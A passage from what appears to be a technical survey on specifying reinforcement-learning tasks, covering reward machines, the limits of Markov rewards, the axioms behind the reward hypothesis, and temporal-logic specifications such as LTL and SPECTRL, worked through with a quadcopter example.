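On the successful flight, the robot starts at (5, 0) with the machine in $u_0$. The robot is already in B, but this has no effect because no row for $u_0$ includes B. At step 5 it is at (6.5, 5), where no predicate holds, and the machine stays in $u_0$. At step 10 it enters A and the machine moves to $u_1$. At step 15 the robot is at (6.5, 5) again, but the augmented state is now different, so the policy can send it down instead of up. At step 20 it reaches B, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the run ends. If the robot had flown straight home from A, it would have entered O on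 the way, the machine would have moved to "failed", and the robot would have received no reward.

A designer can write such a table by hand, have a program build it from a logical formula, or use a language model to draft it. Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general machine, in which each memory state selects a complete reward function $R(s, a, s')$, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies. A general machine with one memory state can represent any Markov reward, and extra states let it represent tasks that involve order and repetition. In one example, an agent has to bring both coffee and mail to an office but may collect them in either order. In another, it has to patrol four places in a loop.

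### Using one experience for every memory state

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to give the augmented state to a standard algorithm. One such algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from each action in each augmented state. After a move that gives reward $r$ and leads to $(s', u')$, it updates the estimate by the rule

$$q(s, u, a) \leftarrow q(s, u, a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a') - q(s, u, a)\,\bigr],$$

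where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the move ends the run, the algorithm leaves out the term for future rewards.

An agent that has the whole table can learn more from each move, because the table gives the reward the same move would have earned in any other memory state and the memory state that would have followed. The learning algorithm can therefore use each move to make one update for every memory state.

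Suppose the quadcopter moves on a grid and, before visiting A, goes from (5, 1) to (5, 0), which is in B. The machine is in $u_0$, so the reward is 0, and ordinary Q-learning learns only that this move earns nothing in $u_0$. But the table shows that the same move would have earned 1 in $u_1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all estimates starting at 0, an update with this reward raises the estimate for "down" at (5, 1) in $u_1$ to 0.5. If the quadcopter later moves from (5, 2) to (5, 1), still without visiting A, the estimate for that move in $u_1$ rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ (with $\gamma = 0.9$).

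The robot can therefore start learning the way home before it has ever found A. Because it can learn the two legs separately, the waiting times for A and B roughly add up, whereas they multiplied with the sparse reward.

The extra updates are valid because the memory state has no effect on how the robot moves. If the robot picked up a heavy box at A and flew differently afterwards, the designer would have to include the box in the environment's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers estimates stored in a table, not those from a neural network.

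The main experiment in 2018 took place in a small simulated office. The agent had four tasks, which included patrolling four places and bringing coffee and mail to an office without stepping on any decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 30 times for 50,000 steps. The method with extra updates quickly learned the best policy for every task. Ordinary Q-learning had not found the best policies by the end. Both methods had access to the memory state, so the advantage came from reusing experience.

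Two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate policy for each subgoal, learned about as quickly but found worse solutions. A policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter. A quadcopter trained this way might take the fastest route to A and arrive in a bad position for the flight home.

In the 2020 experiments, a simulated two-legged robot called the HalfCheetah had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With the extra updates, it completed 9 laps on average by the end of training. With a hierarchical method, it completed about 6, because it ran at full speed up to each point and overshot. A standard algorithm without the extra updates was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

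In another task, the same robot had to pass four markers in a row and received its main reward only at a fifth. The hierarchical method did best and reached the end in under 90 steps. The extra updates helped in only some runs. Unlike the quadcopter, which starts at B, this robot couldn't come across the final goal early, so it had no useful experience to share between memory states. The extra updates also take more computing time.

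Memory also makes reward shaping easier. On the augmented state, the designer can give $u_1$ a higher potential than $u_0$, so the quadcopter no longer loses its credit for A when it leaves. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically from the machine. Their method gives an agent in the coffee task an extra 0.9 even for stepping on a decoration before it has the coffee, but this doesn't change which policy is best, because the extra rewards add up to 0.9 over any complete run. The shaping helped Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous ones.

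### Choosing the payments

The designer still has to choose the numbers in the last column of the table. Suppose they give a reward of 1 for the first arrival at A and another 1 for the safe return to B. The robot can't collect the reward for A repeatedly, because the machine leaves $u_0$ for good, but that reward can still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a long, safe route always reaches A but leaves enough fuel to get home only half the time. On a shorter route, the robot hits the building before reaching A in three runs out of ten, and otherwise always gets home. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ for the long route and $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$ for the short one. The robot therefore takes the long route and completes the task in 50 per cent of runs instead of 70 per cent. If the designer rewards only the return to B, the robot takes the short route.

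Bacchus and colleagues show that "reward the agent for reaching G" can have several meanings. The designer could reward the agent at every step in G, only at the first such step, at every step after it has reached G, or at most once every $k$ steps. An agent that maximises its return will treat these as different tasks. A reward machine can represent each of them, but the designer has to know which one they want.

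### Counting and noisy rewards

A reward machine has a fixed number of memory states, so it can't count without limit. Suppose the task is to visit A any number of times and then visit B exactly as often. If a machine has ten memory states, at least two of the eleven counts from 0 to 10, say 3 and 7, must lead to the same state. The machine then gives the same reward for three visits to B whether the robot visited A three times or seven. A designer can write a machine for any particular number of visits, but no single machine works for every number.

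*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the finite table with a language that can store numbers in variables. In the experiment, an agent moved around a grid of letters. It read a number $N$ at the letter A, then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D $N$ times. It learned the task for every $N$ tested, up to 10. Two methods based on counting automata failed when $N$ was above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined those methods' inputs for larger values.

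The drawback of this added power is that each value of a counter is a separate memory state, so there may be infinitely many states, and the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting $N$. For the quadcopter, a finite machine is always possible, though it may be tedious to write, because a 40-step flight cannot include more than 40 visits to anything.

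Standard reward machines also give exact rewards, while real rewards can vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, uses the example of an agent that finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices fluctuate. Stochastic reward machines attach a probability distribution to each transition instead of a number. This causes little difficulty if the agent already has the machine, because Q-learning averages over the noise and two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

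Noise is a bigger problem when the agent has to infer the reward machine from experience. The same sequence of events may earn 0.95 once and 1 another time, and no machine with fixed rewards can produce both. An earlier inference method tried larger and larger machines to fit the noise, and ran out of time. Corazza and colleagues treat rewards as the same if they fall within a known distance of a common average, and their agent learned the best policy in both test environments. The method needs a bound on the noise in advance, and it can fail if the noise hides the difference between two underlying rewards.

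### Memory in the policy and memory in the reward

A recurrent neural network can give the robot memory without a reward machine. The network passes an internal state from each step to the next, so a policy that uses it could learn to go left on the first visit to M and right on the second. This removes the limit on the policy but doesn't fix the reward. The calculation with $V$ and $W$ still applies, because it made no assumption about the robot's memory. Under a Markov reward on position, even a robot with perfect recall can earn at least as much by circling at A or by going to B first as by doing the task.

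Memory in the reward alone isn't enough either. If the reward is 1 for a completed sequence but the policy's only input is the current cell, the robot succeeds in at most one run out of four. In the corridor task, both the reward and the policy must depend on whether the robot has visited A. A reward machine makes this possible because its memory state determines the reward and is also part of the policy's input.

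A reward that depends on history could also be combined with a recurrent policy, but the network would then have to use the rewards, which may be very few, to learn what to remember. In a test with $N$ fixed at 1, Donnelly and colleagues hid the memory state from one agent while using it to calculate the rewards. After 1,000 attempts, that agent had not learned the task reliably, but agents that could see the memory state had. The first agent had no memory of its own, so the test shows the effect of leaving memory out of the policy, not how well a recurrent network would do.

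Corazza and colleagues come a little closer to testing the reply. They gave a neural network the last 200 event labels as input, and it did much worse than their method of inferring a machine. But this was a single comparison in a small simulated world, and the network had a fixed window of past events instead of recurrent memory, so a better design might do well. A recurrent policy on its own would still lack the machine's table. Without the table, the learning algorithm can't calculate what reward the same move would have earned after a different history, so it can't use one experience to update every memory state.

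## What scalar rewards can and cannot express in general

No Markov reward on position could make the corridor robot go to A and then to B. Researchers have asked how common such failures are and whether they affect all kinds of reward function or only some. The answers depend on what it means for a reward function to express a task.

### What it means to express a task

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence. The reward function's form is its numbers, and its meaning is the ranking of policies produced by adding those numbers up. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. A reward function expresses a task if it produces the right ranking, but researchers disagree about how much of the ranking has to be right.

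The weakest requirement is that one chosen policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can always achieve this for a policy that takes one fixed action in each state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the chosen action and $-1$ for every other. The chosen policy then has a return of 0, and no other policy can do better. This doesn't contradict the corridor example, because the corridor robot must take two different actions in M, so its behaviour is not a fixed policy on cells. The method has little practical use, because a designer who already knew the right action in every state would have nothing left for the agent to learn.

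A designer might instead want a certain set of policies, and no others, to be optimal. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can achieve this only if the set consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The reward therefore can't make the right action in one state depend on the agent's choice in another. It also can't require random behaviour. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

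The strictest requirement is that the reward function ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer this requirement, as do Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that learning algorithms often end up with a suboptimal policy in complex environments, so the reward function has to rank suboptimal policies correctly too.

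### Two states and two actions

Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. The rankings can be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. For each kind, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward can express it.

They use the same small example for all three. An agent has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. The policy $\pi_{12}$ takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and the other policies are named in the same way. Policies $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable, while $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are not.

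Suppose that both actions always move the agent to the other state. Let $x_i$ be the reward for $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $y_j$ the reward for $a_j$ in $s_1$. An agent that starts in $s_0$ and follows $\pi_{ij}$ has the return

$$V_{ij} = x_i + \gamma y_j + \gamma^2 x_i + \gamma^3 y_j + \dots = \frac{x_i + \gamma y_j}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

The two acceptable policies use each of the four rewards once between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

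$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return $V$, the returns of the two unacceptable ones add up to $2V$. Neither can exceed $V$, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal. The designer also can't rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because the two pairs have the same total return. Abel and colleagues point out that changing the discount factor or the way the agent moves between states doesn't help.

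For a similar reason, a reward that depends only on the robot's current cell and move cannot express the task "always move in the same direction". On a grid, the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal in every cell, so a robot that zigzags is optimal too. Adding memory to the state solves this problem, as it did in the corridor. If the state includes the direction of the last move, the designer can penalise turns.

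The designer can also express more tasks by letting acceptable policies have different returns. Suppose that in the two-state example only $\pi_{22}$ is unacceptable. If the other three policies have equal returns, the equation implies that $\pi_{22}$ has the same return. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in both states gives returns of 10 for $\pi_{11}$, 5.3 for $\pi_{12}$, 4.7 for $\pi_{21}$ and 0 for $\pi_{22}$. All three acceptable policies then have higher returns than $\pi_{22}$, though only $\pi_{11}$ is optimal.

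### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. For each policy $\pi$, it first calculates $\rho_\pi(s, a)$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The expected return is then

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Each policy's return is a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visit counts, so the requirement that one policy beats another by at least $\epsilon$ is a linear inequality. Linear programming can then find the rewards, within fixed bounds, that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

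In the two-state example, $\pi_{12}$ must beat $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ must beat $\pi_{22}$. This gives

$$\frac{\gamma(y_2 - y_1)}{1-\gamma^2} \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\gamma(y_1 - y_2)}{1-\gamma^2} \ge \epsilon.$$

Adding the two gives $0 \ge 2\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ can't be positive.

Comparing every pair of policies would soon become impossible as the number of states grows. With three actions, there are 81 policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With twenty states, each acceptable policy has at most 40 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because improving a policy's action in one state at a time eventually makes the policy optimal. If every acceptable policy is better than every neighbour,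 no series of improvements can lead out of the acceptable set, so the optimal policy is in that set. A series of improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through a neighbour to enter the set. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

The algorithm is efficient, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the list of acceptable policies. But the designer has to supply that list and know how the environment works. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, finding rewards that produce a given ranking is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

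Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate what share of tasks a Markov reward can express. For each data point, they tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies, by default in random environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. More sets were expressible when acceptable policies could have different returns. Fewer sets were expressible as they grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike.

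Similarity matters because, if the agent can reach all four states, two policies that differ in more than one state can't be the only optimal ones. Some mixture of the two would also be optimal. Each of the 81 policies differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so this rules out nine pairs in ten. These figures don't show how often real designers will run into the problem, because the tasks people choose are not much like random sets of policies.

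A second experiment used the algorithm to design rewards for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways in 35 per cent of moves. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose moves that couldn't take it into the fire and relied on slips to make progress. With the designed rewards, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and $-1$ for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because those rewards make other policies optimal.

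A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may also be unable to find one reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the agent should take $a_1$ in state $s_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s_2$. In the first, $a_1$ keeps the agent where it is and $a_2$ moves it to the other state, so the agent ends up staying in $s_1$. In the second, the effects are swapped, so the same policy keeps the agent in $s_2$. A reward that depends only on the state must favour $s_1$ in the first environment and $s_2$ in the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both.

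The proof doesn't cover rewards that also depend on the action. In this example, a reward of 0 for the right actions and $-1$ for the wrong ones would work in both environments, though the designer would again have to know the right actions in advance. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for action-dependent rewards, but don't prove it.

### Why one reward can only be a weighted sum

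Suppose a designer has written one reward function for reaching B and another for staying out of O, and has a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each, $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking in the same environment. They prove that if any reward can do it, a weighted sum can:

$$R(s, a) = w_1 R_1(s, a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s, a).$$

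The proof uses the linearity of expected return in the visit counts. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return is the average of theirs. (An agent that can't remember the toss can still get the same discounted visit counts by choosing randomly in each state.) If a single reward reproduces the ranking, its expected return must average in the same way, and the only functions of $J_1, \dots, J_k$ that do so are weighted sums plus a constant.

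A single scalar reward can't express many natural ways of combining goals. Suppose the designer ranks policies by their worst score on any goal. One policy scores 1 for safety and 0 for reaching B, and another scores 0 for safety and 1 for reaching B. A coin toss between them averages 0.5 on each goal, so it ranks above both. Under a single reward, the coin toss earns the average of the two policies' returns, so it can't rank above both.

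A single scalar reward also cannot express a threshold. Suppose that any policy with a safety score of at least 0.7 is acceptable, and all acceptable policies are equally good. One policy scores 0.9 and another 0.5. An agent that mixes the two, choosing the first in three runs out of four, scores 0.8 on average, so it should tie with the first policy. But a reward that gives the mixture the same return as the first policy must also give the second policy that return, although the second is unacceptable.

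A scalar reward cannot express a strict priority for safety because even the smallest improvement in safety must outweigh any gain in reaching B, and no finite weight is large enough for that. The only exceptions to these rules are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

These results concern the ranking of all policies, including random ones. A weighted sum can still rank the right policy first, as it did for the 12-step detour with a penalty between 4.0 and 24.5. Skalse and Abate's theorem is a stronger argument against weighted sums if the agent is likely to end up with a suboptimal policy.

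They also prove a result about risk. A person may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually describe this preference with a curved function of the total, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. For $\gamma \ge 0.5$, if the return of one Markov reward is a function of another's return across all possible runs, that function can only rescale the return and add a constant, so it cannot be curved. The difficulty is again memory, because whether to take a gamble may depend on how much the agent has already collected. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, the state already contains this information and the problem can disappear.

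### Tasks about what the agent could have done

The task "always be able to return to the start" differs from "return to the start" because it is about what is possible, whether or not the agent ever goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. A modal task for the quadcopter would be never to fly anywhere from which it couldn't get home on its remaining fuel.

A designer who knows exactly how the environment works can express the task with an ordinary Markov reward by penalising the states from which return is impossible. But those states differ between environments. In a stronger headwind, the quadcopter would need more fuel to get home from the same place. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. They consider this a serious limit because the purpose of reinforcement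 learning is to let agents work in environments that nobody has fully described.

Linear temporal logic, the most common temporal logic, also cannot express requirements about what could have happened, because its formulas are true or false only of what happens in a run. Other logics can express such requirements. Skalse and Abate outline, but have not tested, a learning method in which the agent learns its main task and also estimates how well it could do each thing it must remain able to do.

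### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that a reward function can express any task. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for.

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, or between probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, it always produces the preferred distribution. Abel and colleagues instead start from a set of policies. Bowling and colleagues object that if the goal is already a policy, the agent only has to carry it out, which takes little intelligence.

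Their first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number. If the quadcopter's designer prefers whichever policy is more likely to complete "A, then B, never O", that preference satisfies all four conditions.

Completeness requires the designer to be able to rank any two options or judge them equally good. Two probabilities of success can always be compared this way, but a designer who couldn't say whether a broken window was better than, worse than, or just as bad as a missing photograph would violate the axiom. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so a designer who prefers the detour to the straight route and the straight route to waiting must also prefer the detour to waiting.

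Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the designer mixes each with the same third option in the same proportion. If one route succeeds in 70 per cent of flights and another in 50 per cent, replacing half of the flights on each route with certain failure lowers the success rates to 35 and 25 per cent, and the first route is still better.

Limits on average cost can violate this axiom, as the earlier example of the 40-step detour shows. With a limit of 0.3 expected steps in O, only the detour is acceptable, so it is better than the straight route. If waiting replaces 70 per cent of the flights on each route, both mixtures meet the limit, but the straight route has an expected return of 2.44 and the detour only 0.39, so the straight route is now better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes don't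 always fit their definition of a goal.

Continuity requires that if one option is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third. For example, a route that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of certain success and a 0.3 chance of certain failure. A strict priority for safety violates this requirement. Suppose that success is better than waiting at A, but any risk of entering O is worse than waiting. A gamble between success and entering O is then worse than waiting if the chance of entering O is above zero and better if it is zero, so no gamble is exactly as good as waiting.

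### A yes/no verdict is also a number

If a preference satisfies these four axioms, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem each history $h$ can be given a utility $u(h)$, a number chosen so that the better option always has the higher expected utility. For the quadcopter, $u(h)$ can be the 0-or-1 reward for a completed flight, whose expected value is the satisfaction probability. Subramani and colleagues define the objective for linear temporal logic in the same way, as the expected value of a formula that is 1 for runs that satisfy it and 0 for all others.

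The strongest argument for the reward hypothesis is that a yes/no verdict on a whole run is itself a scalar, and an agent can maximise its expected value. Maximising the probability of satisfying a temporal logic specification, for example, is maximising the expected value of a scalar. The corridor, the two-state example and the zigzagging robot are therefore evidence against Markov rewards on the given state, but not against evaluating behaviour with a single number.

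Bowling and colleagues show how to turn the utility into rewards for individual steps. The reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. The sum of these rewards over a run is the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history. The quadcopter receives 1 when it reaches B after A and 0 at every other step. If the run continued after that and the robot entered O, it would receive $-1$, because the flight would no longer satisfy "never O".

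This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate it in general. They therefore add a fifth axiom, which holds exactly when a Markov reward is enough. In terms of utility, it requires each possible step $t$ to have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all histories $h_1$ and $h_2$,

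$$u(t \cdot h_1) - u(t \cdot h_2) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(h_1) - u(h_2)\bigr].$$

Here $t$ is a step that comes before the histories. It may reduce the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order or create a difference where there was none.

The running task breaks this rule. Let $h_1$ be a safe flight to B and $h_2$ a period of hovering in open air. Neither visits A, so both have utility 0. If a step in A comes first, $h_1$ completes the task and $h_2$ doesn't, so their utilities become 1 and 0. The equation then requires $1 = \gamma(t) \times 0$, which is impossible. The two-state task also breaks the rule, because whether $a_1$ or $a_2$ is better in one state depends on what the agent did in the other.

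The requirement to visit A first causes the failure, not the ban on O. In the simpler task "reach B without entering O first", every continuation fails after a step into O and succeeds after a safe arrival in B. The future makes no difference in either case, so $\gamma(t) = 0$. At all other steps, $\gamma(t) = 1$ and the equation holds. If each observation includes the reward machine's memory state, the machine's rewards are enough for the original task, with a discount of 0 where the run ends and 1 elsewhere.

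The discount in this solution varies from step to step. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis (2019) with arguing that a fixed discount can't represent every preference that people might consider rational. Suppose the quadcopter can take a 20-step route that succeeds in 90 per cent of flights or a 36-step route that succeeds in 95 per cent. With a fixed $\gamma$ of 0.99, the short route is worth 0.74 and the long one 0.66, so the agent takes the short route even though it is more likely to fail. With the varying discount, it takes the long route.

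### The dispute over whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the broader claim that intelligence and all its abilities, as Bowling and colleagues quote it, "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that scalar reward is not enough. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, they argued from biological evidence and other qualitative considerations that several rewards capture aspects of intelligence that one reward can't. Vamplew and colleagues' paper was about the best foundation for general intelligence, not whether a given task has a reward function. A proof that a reward function exists does not show that an agent could learn from it.

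Other critics question the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the completeness axiom leaves no room for values that people can't compare, which is how some philosophers see happiness and justice. The independence axiom excludes some attitudes to risk. Abel and his colleagues don't reject the reward hypothesis, but they want researchers to know what they give up by writing a reward function and to consider other ways of stating goals.

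*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this criticism to animals. A scalar reward can handle many drives, such as hunger and thirst, because a fixed function can combine them into one number and the state can include whatever changes their importance. Drives with a minimum level are harder to represent. If the animal has to meet the minimum on average, an unacceptable strategy can become acceptable when mixed with a safe option, which violates independence. The paper also cites findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals rather than one uniform reward. These findings are evidence about how brains learn, but they don't show that a scalar could not represent the animal's goals.

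The objection about minimum levels applies only to requirements on an average, such as "spend at most 0.3 steps in O on average", which violates independence. Each run either meets or breaks the requirement "never spend more than two steps in O", so a designer can give it a utility of 1 or 0 and maximise the probability of meeting it. Limits on averages and strict priorities between goals remain outside the hypothesis. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes axioms for strict priorities.

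A yes/no verdict treats all failures alike. A quadcopter that waits safely at A and one that crashes into the building both score 0. If the designer thinks the crash is worse, they can assign utilities of, for example, 1 to success, 0 to waiting and $-10$ to crashing. The result is still a scalar, but the designer again has to choose how much a crash should count.

Replacing rewards with logic also has drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines, linear temporal logic and several rewards at once. They argue that none is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and formulas in linear temporal logic can each express some rankings that the other can't. In a deterministic environment, for example, a deterministic policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so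 a single formula can sort such policies into only two groups. A discounted reward can also rank the successful policies by how quickly they finish.

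## Stating the task in temporal logic

The phrase "A, then B, never O" is ambiguous for some runs. A quadcopter might pass through B on its way to A, or get home safely and then drift into the building. We have to decide whether such runs count as successes before we can maximise the probability of success. A formula in temporal logic removes the ambiguity because it is either true or false of every possible run.

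*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify computer programs, including parallel ones. Linear temporal logic, which grew out of this work, describes runs that never end, so it suits an operating system better than a 40-step flight. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits the version for finite runs to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). The two versions have the same grammar and differ only in how they treat the end of a run.

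### Next, until, eventually and always

The simplest formulas are predicates, such as "in A". Designers can join them with "and", "or" and "not", and can add operators that refer to later steps. Every formula is true or false at each step of a run, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. For a run with steps 0 to $n-1$, *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives truth conditions that amount to the following:

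| Formula | Symbols | True at step $i$ when |
|---|---|---|
| next $\varphi$ | X or ○ | step $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | U | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ | F or ◇ | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or at some later step |
| always $\varphi$ | G or □ | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and at every later step |

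*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines "eventually $\varphi$" as short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" as short for "not eventually not $\varphi$".

"Until" requires its second part to happen, so "not O until B" is false if the robot stays out of O but never reaches B. "Eventually" and "always" include the current step, so if A and B overlapped, a single step in the overlap would make "A and eventually B" true. A designer who wants a separate visit to B can write "A and next eventually B".

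Formulas can behave unexpectedly at the end of a finite run. Suppose the robot has to leave A one step after it arrives, which the designer writes as "always, if in A, then next not in A". If the run stops while the robot is in A, there is no next step, so "next not in A" is false and the run fails. *LeanLTL* (2025) describes a second operator, weak next, which is automatically true at the last step. With weak next, the same run passes. "Eventually always in A" is also weaker than it seems. On a finite run, it is true whenever the robot is in A at the last step, because "always" then covers only that step.

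### The running task as a formula

In this notation, the running task is

$$\text{eventually}\,(A \wedge \text{eventually}\, B)\;\wedge\;\text{always}\,\neg O,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Littman and colleagues use the first half of the formula for a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and then deliver them. The nesting is what fixes the order. "Eventually A and eventually B" would be true of a robot that visited B first and never went back.

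Here are three runs of four steps each, where a dash means that the robot is in open air:

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | A | – | B | yes |
| Wrong order | – | B | – | A | no |
| Through O | – | A | O | B | no |

We can check a run by starting with the innermost part of the formula. In the correct run, the robot is in B at step 3, so "eventually B" is true at all four steps. The robot is in A at step 1, so "A and eventually B" is true there, which makes "eventually (A and eventually B)" true at step 0. The robot never enters O, so the second half of the formula is also true.

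In the second run, "eventually B" is true at steps 0 and 1 but false afterwards, because the only visit to B is over. The robot reaches A at step 3, so it is never in A with a visit to B still to come. In the third run, the first half of the formula is true, but "always not O" is false because the robot is in O at step 2.

The formula permits an early visit to B. If the robot goes to B, then to A, then back to B, the second visit to B satisfies the formula and the first makes no difference. To forbid the early visit, the designer can add "not B until A", which rules out this run but still allows the correct one.

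Adding "not B until A" would be a mistake for the quadcopter, which takes off from (5, 0), a point in B. The formula would be false at step 0, so every policy would have a satisfaction probability of zero and the agent would have nothing to learn. "B until (not B until A)" works because it lets the quadcopter start in B and leave, but not return before it has visited A.

"Always not O" still applies after the robot gets home. The reward machine described earlier ended the run at B, so nothing afterwards could count against the robot. To express the same rule in logic, a designer can write "not O until (A and (not O until B))".

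### The same task in SPECTRL

Jothimurugan and colleagues designed a smaller language, SPECTRL, for people who think of a task as a list of things to do. If $b$ stands for a predicate, a specification $\varphi$ takes one of four forms:

$$\varphi ::= \text{achieve } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ ensuring } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1;\, \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2$$

- "Achieve $b$" is true of a run if $b$ is true at some step.
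- "$\varphi_1$ ensuring $b$" is true if $\varphi_1$ is true of the run and $b$ is true at every step.
- "$\varphi_1;\, \varphi_2$" is true if someone could cut the run in two so that $\varphi_1$ is true of the first part and $\varphi_2$ of the second.
- "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" is true if at least one of the two is true of the run.

The running task becomes

$$\text{achieve (reach } A;\ \text{reach } B) \text{ ensuring avoid } O.$$

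To require that the battery never run out, the designer replaces "avoid O" with "avoid O and fuel > 0". "Ensuring" can also apply to only one leg of the journey. Under "(achieve reach A ensuring avoid O); achieve reach B", the robot must avoid the building on the way out but may fly through it on the way home.

Unlike temporal logic, SPECTRL has no "not" for whole specifications and no "and" between them. To ask for visits to three places in any order, a designer has to list all six sequences and join them with "or", and five places would require 120. In linear temporal logic, "eventually A and eventually B and eventually C" is enough. Jothimurugan and colleagues accepted these restrictions so that a program could automatically turn any SPECTRL specification into shaped rewards.

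### Maximising the probability of satisfaction

When a specification $\varphi$ replaces the reward function, the agent's aim is to find

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \Pr(\text{a run of } \pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi).$$

The designer no longer chooses weights for A, B and O. In the earlier example, only the detour can satisfy the task, so it is the best of the three options at every length. With a weighted sum, the penalties that worked depended on the length.

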